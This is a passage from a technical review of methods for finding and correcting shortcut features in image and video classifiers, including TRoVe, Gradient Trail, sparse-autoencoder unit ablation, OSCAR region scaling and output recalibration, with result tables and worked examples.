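Delzer and Bender also found that the validation set had too few exceptions to be reliable for choosing between models or settings. Suppose one version of a model has a true accuracy of 80% on the smallest group and another has 60%. If the developer compares them on only five images from that group, and the results are independent, the worse version will do at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time.

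The same problem affects the settings of a discovery method, such as the number of clusters. Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings using 20 extra models whose blind spots they knew. They found that different settings could make a large difference, and that two settings with almost the same average result could lead a method to find different blind spots. A developer who has only one model and doesn't know its blind spots can't choose settings this way.

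### From injected to natural shortcuts

The test sets differ most in how they create the bias and in whether they vary its strength or number:

| Test set | Source of the bias | Strength | Biases per model | What made discovery harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues, correlation settings | Selected training data | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | One | Weaker slices |
| Plumb and colleagues, synthetic images | Wrong labels | Almost always wrong in the blind spot | One to three | More blind spots, and more specific ones |
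| Varma and colleagues | Edited training data | Correlation of 0.7 to 0.95 | One | No results by strength |
| Li and colleagues | A formula | Strong or weak | One, or two in ten extra models | Weaker and unusual dependencies, or two alternatives |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Edited training data | Strong only | One | A feature that is hard to see |

TRoVe achieved its near-perfect results under some of the easiest conditions in this table. In 88 of its 101 models, the correlation was at least 0.9, as strong as the link between bird and background in Waterbirds. Only one model had a correlation of 0.7. If Varma and colleagues trained similar numbers of models at each strength, their checks must have removed most of the weaker shortcuts.

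The images are also easy to cluster. Apart from the red feature, they differ only in the position of a small circle, so red is likely to form its own cluster. Frames from real videos are harder to cluster because they often show several features at once. TRoVe's result is therefore good evidence that its scores can rank a well-separated feature correctly, but only weak evidence that it will extract the right features from ordinary videos. SpotCheck's results suggest that performance could be much worse on real videos, since PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 88% to 48% on photographs, even with easier thresholds.

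Varma and colleagues also checked whether TRoVe works on existing models. It flagged an average of 134.5 features for four image models, such as CLIP, and 84.5 for six video models. The image models can't use movement because they represent a video as the average of its frames, so we would expect this difference if TRoVe measures reliance on static features. But a model that makes more mistakes could also have more flagged features, and the ranges overlap (92 to 195 features for the image models and 36 to 116 for the video models).

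Varma and colleagues also checked some flagged features more directly by comparing accuracy with and without the feature, as they did for trees in the "swinging on something" clips. They report five such checks on videos and one on X-rays. In all six, accuracy was 13.5 to 27.9 percentage points lower when the feature was present. The largest gap was for ViCLIP-L on "sticking tongue out" when a baby was in view. But TRoVe flagged 511 features across the seven models, and nothing indicates that these six are typical. The video checks also used the same clips as the search, so an accuracy gap that arose by chance would probably appear in both.

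## Correcting predictions at test time

A test-time correction changes a model's input, internal representation or output during prediction, without changing the trained weights. This suits a developer who can't retrain the model, for example because another organisation supplied it. Varma and colleagues tried it on three video models after using TRoVe to find which static features caused errors.

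### What TRoVe flagged in existing models

TRoVe flagged fewer features in larger models of the same family. It flagged 36 in the largest of three XCLIP models, and 66 and 81 in the two smaller ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely less on static features, but larger models also make fewer mistakes, which could lower the count by itself.

TRoVe linked "sneezing" and "cracking neck" to static features in all six video models. Both actions are short, and the models saw only eight frames of each clip, so these classes may simply be hard to recognise. TRoVe flagged no features in any of the models for 185 of the 400 classes.

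Varma and colleagues also ran TRoVe on VideoCLIP-XL with Kinetics600, a larger version of Kinetics400. Trees again ranked first, this time as a cause of errors on "swinging on something". This only modestly confirms the earlier result, because Kinetics600 includes most of Kinetics400. TRoVe also found a new link between trampolines and errors on "backflip".

### New prompts for the affected clips

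The video models compare clips with phrases, called prompts, so a developer can change their predictions by rewording the prompts. For each flagged cluster, Varma and colleagues used CoOp, an existing method that learns prompts from labelled examples, to adjust the prompts to classify the cluster's validation clips as accurately as possible. These clips come from every class, not just the one with the raised error rate.

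At prediction time, the correction assigns each frame of a new clip to its nearest cluster. If any frame falls in a flagged cluster, the model uses the prompts for that cluster. Otherwise it uses the ordinary prompts, so its predictions on clips without a flagged feature cannot change. Like the search, the correction needs only class labels.

Varma and colleagues tested the correction on new Kinetics400 clips that contained any of the 20 top-ranked features. They report accuracy for all these clips and for those in the affected classes, such as "swinging on something" clips with trees. From their percentages and clip counts, we can also work out the accuracy on the remaining clips. A prediction is correct in the top 5 if the right label is among the model's five best guesses:

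| Model | Affected classes, top 5 | Remaining clips, top 5 | Affected classes, top 1 | Remaining clips, top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% → 94.4% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 61.8% | 60.7% → 56.4% |
| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% → 95.8% | 77.0% → 75.4% | 24.2% → 62.1% | 45.5% → 49.5% |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% → 96.9% | 77.9% → 78.6% | 23.5% → 63.3% | 48.4% → 48.4% |

The "up to 111%" improvement that Varma and colleagues report is ViCLIP-B's relative gain on the affected classes, from 45.3% to 95.8%. The gains on these classes are also large in absolute terms, but each model had fewer than 100 clips in them. Overall accuracy on clips with flagged features rose for all three models. For VideoCLIP-XL, however, much of the gain in top-1 accuracy on the affected classes was offset by losses in other classes. The new prompts raised the number of correctly classified clips by 39 in the affected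 classes and lowered it by 25 in the rest.

It is less clear that the gains come from knowing the shortcuts. CoOp learns from labelled examples, so its prompts might improve accuracy on almost any group of clips. The results on Something-Something V2, the dataset designed to make single frames useless, strengthen this suspicion. Varma and colleagues attribute VideoCLIP-XL's low accuracy there to general limitations in reasoning, not static features, yet the same correction raised accuracy from 7.3% to 97.6% on the affected classes and from 30.0% to 50.5% on all clips with flagged features.

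Varma and colleagues don't report a control that learns prompts on randomly chosen clusters of the same size. If those prompts helped as much, the developer could skip the search for shortcuts and tune the prompts on the whole validation set.

### Subtracting concept directions

Learned prompts work only for models that compare images with text. For an ordinary classifier, a correction can change the internal representation instead. Gradient Trail, which scores concept directions by how they change when a gradient step corrects a mistake, provides directions to remove from that representation.

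Vitry and colleagues first merge the concepts from all classes into one set, combining any that are nearly identical. For a new image with activations a, they estimate the amount uₖ of each concept. They then subtract the concepts with a score above 0.55, which form the set B, and restore the original length of the vector:

- a_sup = a − Σ uₖwₖ, summed over the concepts k in B
- a_new = a_sup × ‖a‖ / ‖a_sup‖

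Here wₖ is the direction of concept k. The unchanged final stage of the classifier makes its prediction from a_new.

Subtracting a concept's contribution from the activations removes less than deleting everything in the concept's direction. Suppose the direction for the sea is (1, 0), the direction for webbed feet is (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains three units of sea and four of feet. Its activations are (5.4, 3.2). Subtracting the sea's contribution leaves (2.4, 3.2), which is the feet's full contribution. Deleting everything in the sea's direction would leave (0, 3.2), losing the 2.4 that came from the feet. The advantage disappears if the method estimates the amounts of sea and feet wrongly.

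Vitry and colleagues tested the correction on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour usually matches the digit. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. For the digits, they varied the validation set used to find the concepts:

| Data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
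| Waterbirds | 82.1% → 86.4% | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 95.3% → 94.9% | 43.4% → 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Digits, same colour bias in validation | 76.7% → 76.4% | 31.2% → 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Digits, no colour bias in validation | 76.7% → 74.1% | 31.2% → 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Digits, different colour bias in validation | 76.7% → 76.9% | 31.2% → 30.4% | 19.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the score found directions worth removing, because removing random directions did not help the worst group. The comparison on CelebA is less certain, because removing random directions had almost no effect on average but the results varied widely between runs.

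On the digits, the correction lowered average worst-group accuracy in all three settings. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network represents colour and shape in overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other. Consistent with this, the method flagged an average of 2.7 concepts for removal in the setting where accuracy fell least and 5.7 in the setting where it fell most.

The correction also harmed digit classifiers that had learned no colour shortcut. It still flagged one or two concepts per model on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the validation set. A developer should therefore confirm that a model relies on a flagged concept before removing it.

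The method scores the concepts without shortcut labels, but Vitry and colleagues used the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and the digits to choose its settings. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings unchanged.

### Switching off sparse autoencoder units

If directions in a network mix the shortcut with relevant evidence, a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate the two before the correction removes anything. Marks, Rager and colleagues proposed this for language models in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In their method, SHIFT, a person looks at what the influential units respond to and switches off those irrelevant to the task.

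The main test of SHIFT used a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Deleting gendered words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies can also solve this test, so success on it is weak evidence that SHIFT could remove a shortcut that doesn't depend on a few obvious words.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues apply a similar idea to image classifiers, but choose the units automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the last layer before the output. On a small set of images with shortcut labels, they correlate each unit's activation with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, rebuild the representation from the other units, and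 pass it to the original output layer.

One test used photographs of skin tumours. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign of a benign tumour. The worst group is malignant tumours with bandages, and classifying these as benign could delay treatment.

Ahsan and colleagues compared their method with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on data with group labels. These are the worst-group accuracies with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups:

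| Data and network | No correction | Units off, 25 labels | DFR, 25 labels | Units off, 200 labels | DFR, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumours, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin tumours, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

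Switching off units did especially well when labels were scarce, and average accuracy rose in every case. With 200 labels per group, retraining the last layer did about as well as switching off units on ResNet-50 and better on AlexNet, an older and simpler network. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The labelled images don't have to cover every class. Using only benign images, 25 with bandages and 25 without, the method still raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy to 74.3%. This helps in medicine, where images of malignant tumours with bandages may be too rare to collect. Because the labelled images all have the same diagnosis, the method also can't confuse the bandage with the diagnosis.

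The rise in worst-group accuracy shows that the classifier depends on the selected units, at least as a group, which the correlations alone don't show. However, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the units were turned off. The representation must therefore be highly redundant, and the method does not identify precisely which units carry the shortcut.

The objection to SHIFT's test partly applies here, because a bandage is a distinct object that someone could erase from the photograph. Ahsan and colleagues reply that editing medical images is difficult and may introduce new artefacts.

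### Turning image regions up or down

Achara and colleagues also use OSCAR's comparisons with an attribute model and a model trained on balanced data to correct predictions. They give each region a score:

region score = contribution to the match with the attribute model − contribution to the match with the balanced model

Regions with positive scores seem to support the shortcut, and those with negative scores seem to support the task. For hair colour in CelebA, the regions linked to the shortcut include the lower part of the face. The correction multiplies the features in positive regions by one factor and those in negative regions by another, just before the network combines features from different parts of the image.

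Achara and colleagues chose the two factors by trying different values on three-quarters of the test images and measuring accuracy on the remaining quarter. They rotated the quarters so that every image served once for evaluation. As a control, they moved the region scores to other parts of the image:

| Data and network | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group with moved scores |
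|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 68.5% → 85.1% | 20.8% → 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 70.2% → 74.4% | 17.2% → 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 65.6% → 66.3% | 25.9% → 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 65.7% → 65.1% | 34.6% → 33.4% | 26.1% |

The 54-point gain in worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on CelebA is the largest among these methods, but it was not repeated in the other cases. On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose slightly for one network and fell slightly for the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that this is because the correction uses the same regions for every patient, while fluid around the lungs can appear in different places. In CelebA, the hair is usually in the same place.

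The tuning also favours the method because it used test images with group labels, which were balanced across groups, unlike the original training data. The evaluation images were separate, but a developer without a similar balanced set could not choose the factors this way.

Achara and colleagues intentionally let some settings reverse a region's contribution instead of just ignoring the region, so a feature that used to count towards "blond" can count against it. This might offset traces of the shortcut in other regions, but it could also cause mistakes on images where the shortcut agrees with the correct label.

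### Different corrections for different images

A single map for the whole dataset can be wrong for many of its images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore map shortcut and task regions separately for each image, using the same three kinds of model. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to find eight recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups, in the maps. Unlike the groups in worst-group accuracy, these are not defined by class and shortcut labels.

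The patterns can show where errors are concentrated. For one pattern in CelebA, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of the ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, which suggests that the model often failed on blond men.

The correction has to deal with regions that contain both kinds of evidence. It treats the shortcut map s and the task map t as vectors of length 1, and subtracts from each map the part it shares with the other:

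- shortcut remainder = s − (s · t)t
- task remainder = t − (s · t)s

It replaces negative values with zero and divides each remainder by its largest value, giving S and T. The factor for each region is then:

factor = (1 − S) × (1 + T)

Suppose an image has three regions, with s = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and t = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.36, which gives:

| Region | S | T | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
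| Background | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the bird | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Middle of the bird | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The correction removes features from the background, doubles those from the middle of the bird and slightly weakens those at the edge. The formula has no strength setting to tune on group labels.

Achara and colleagues tested it on five datasets with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. With maps averaged over the recurring patterns, average accuracy rose and the average gap shrank in all ten combinations of dataset and network. The gap shrank by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points, but two of the smallest reductions, both on ResNet-50, were well within the variation between training runs.

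In two datasets, the shortcut was the source of the image, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue sample. Differences in staining, colour or resolution between sources can affect the whole image, so there may be no separate region to suppress. Suppressing shortcut regions without strengthening task regions did not reliably reduce the gap on these datasets.

A correction may also leave enough of the shortcut for the model to keep using it. To test this, Achara and colleagues recalculated the maps after the first correction and suppressed the remaining shortcut regions, continuing for five rounds. On CelebA, the vision transformer still matched the attribute model after the first round, with an average partial correlation of 0.110. After five rounds, the correlation had fallen to −0.025, and the total reduction in the gap had grown from 4.0 to 9.8 points.

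However, this correlation is an unreliable measure of success. On skin tumours it barely changed between the first and fifth rounds (0.079 and 0.078), while the reduction in the gap fell from 7.4 to 6.5 points. Even a near-zero correlation wouldn't prove that the shortcut was gone, because the remaining regions may still contain it in another form.

### Recalibrating the output

When a developer knows the value of the shortcut feature for each image, the simplest correction is to adjust the model's output separately for each value. The developer can use one decision threshold for images with water and another for images with land, or adjust the probabilities to match how common each class is in new data.

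Let q be the share of waterbirds among the training images with a given background, and let q′ be the share expected in new data. If the classifier combined the evidence from the bird and the background correctly for its training data, the adjusted odds are:

new odds = old odds × [(1 − q) / q] × [q′ / (1 − q′)]

Suppose that 95% of the training images with water show waterbirds, but waterbirds and landbirds are equally common on water in the new data. The classifier gives a landbird on water an 80% probability of being a waterbird, which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by the training odds of 19 to 1 gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17%, so the prediction is now correct. A waterbird on water with an original probability of 99% still gets 84%.

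The same adjustment would harm a classifier that ignores the background. If the classifier gave a waterbird on water a 90% probability of being a waterbird, the formula would reduce this to 32% and create a mistake. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can also rely on a shortcut more than its frequency in the training data justifies. The formula would then correct too little. Estimating the adjustment from validation images with group labels is safer.

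Recalibration also cannot change the ranking of images with the same background. If a landbird on water gets a higher waterbird score than a waterbird on water, it will still score higher afterwards, because the same rule adjusts both scores. The methods that change the representation could reverse their order.

### Whether retraining would be better

OSCAR and the spatial patterns both need a second model that has learned the same task from balanced data. If a developer can train that model, they might simply use it instead. Achara and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst groups for both models, so we can compare the balanced model with the corrected one. These are the gaps for the vision transformers, in percentage points:

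| Data | No correction | After one round | After five rounds | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tissue samples | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin tumours | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

The balanced model has the smallest gap every time. A correction could still be worthwhile if the balanced model is less accurate for other reasons, such as having less training data. Balancing a dataset often means discarding examples, as Achara and colleagues point out. But a developer who chooses a test-time correction to avoid retraining will gain little from a method that requires training two new models.

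Retraining also did much better than Gradient Trail's correction. Vitry and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.8% and 53.8% for Gradient Trail. DFR used a larger network on Waterbirds, but both methods used a ResNet-50 on CelebA. DFR needs group labels and access to the last layer, while Gradient Trail needs only class labels once its settings are fixed. Gradient Trail is therefore more useful when group labels are unavailable than as a general replacement for retraining.

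### When the cue is sometimes useful

Most of the gains in average accuracy come from test sets where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the new data resemble the training data, the same correction may lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images where the shortcut agrees with the label and 50% where it conflicts, and a correction changes these figures to 92% and 80%:

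| Share of images where the shortcut agrees | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 91.4% |

Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are. Missing a malignant skin tumour because of a bandage may be much worse than sending a few more benign tumours for a second examination. In a bird survey at one lake, the lower average accuracy might matter more.

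A cue can also be a shortcut for one class and part of the definition of another. The models that Varma and colleagues studied often misclassify a baby sticking its tongue out as "baby waking up". But recognising the baby is necessary for the class "crawling baby", so removing all evidence of babies would harm correct predictions of that class. The learned prompts avoid this by leaving the representation intact and changing how the model compares it with the class names. They can still shift mistakes to other classes, as the results for VideoCLIP-XL show.

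Gradient Trail's correction carries more of this risk because it removes a concept from every image. On CelebA, the patches of hair that seemed to show length and shape also show colour, which the classifier is meant to predict. Worst-group accuracy rose when the correction removed the flagged concepts, so they probably contained some shortcut information. Average accuracy fell slightly, which could mean they also contained some relevant information.
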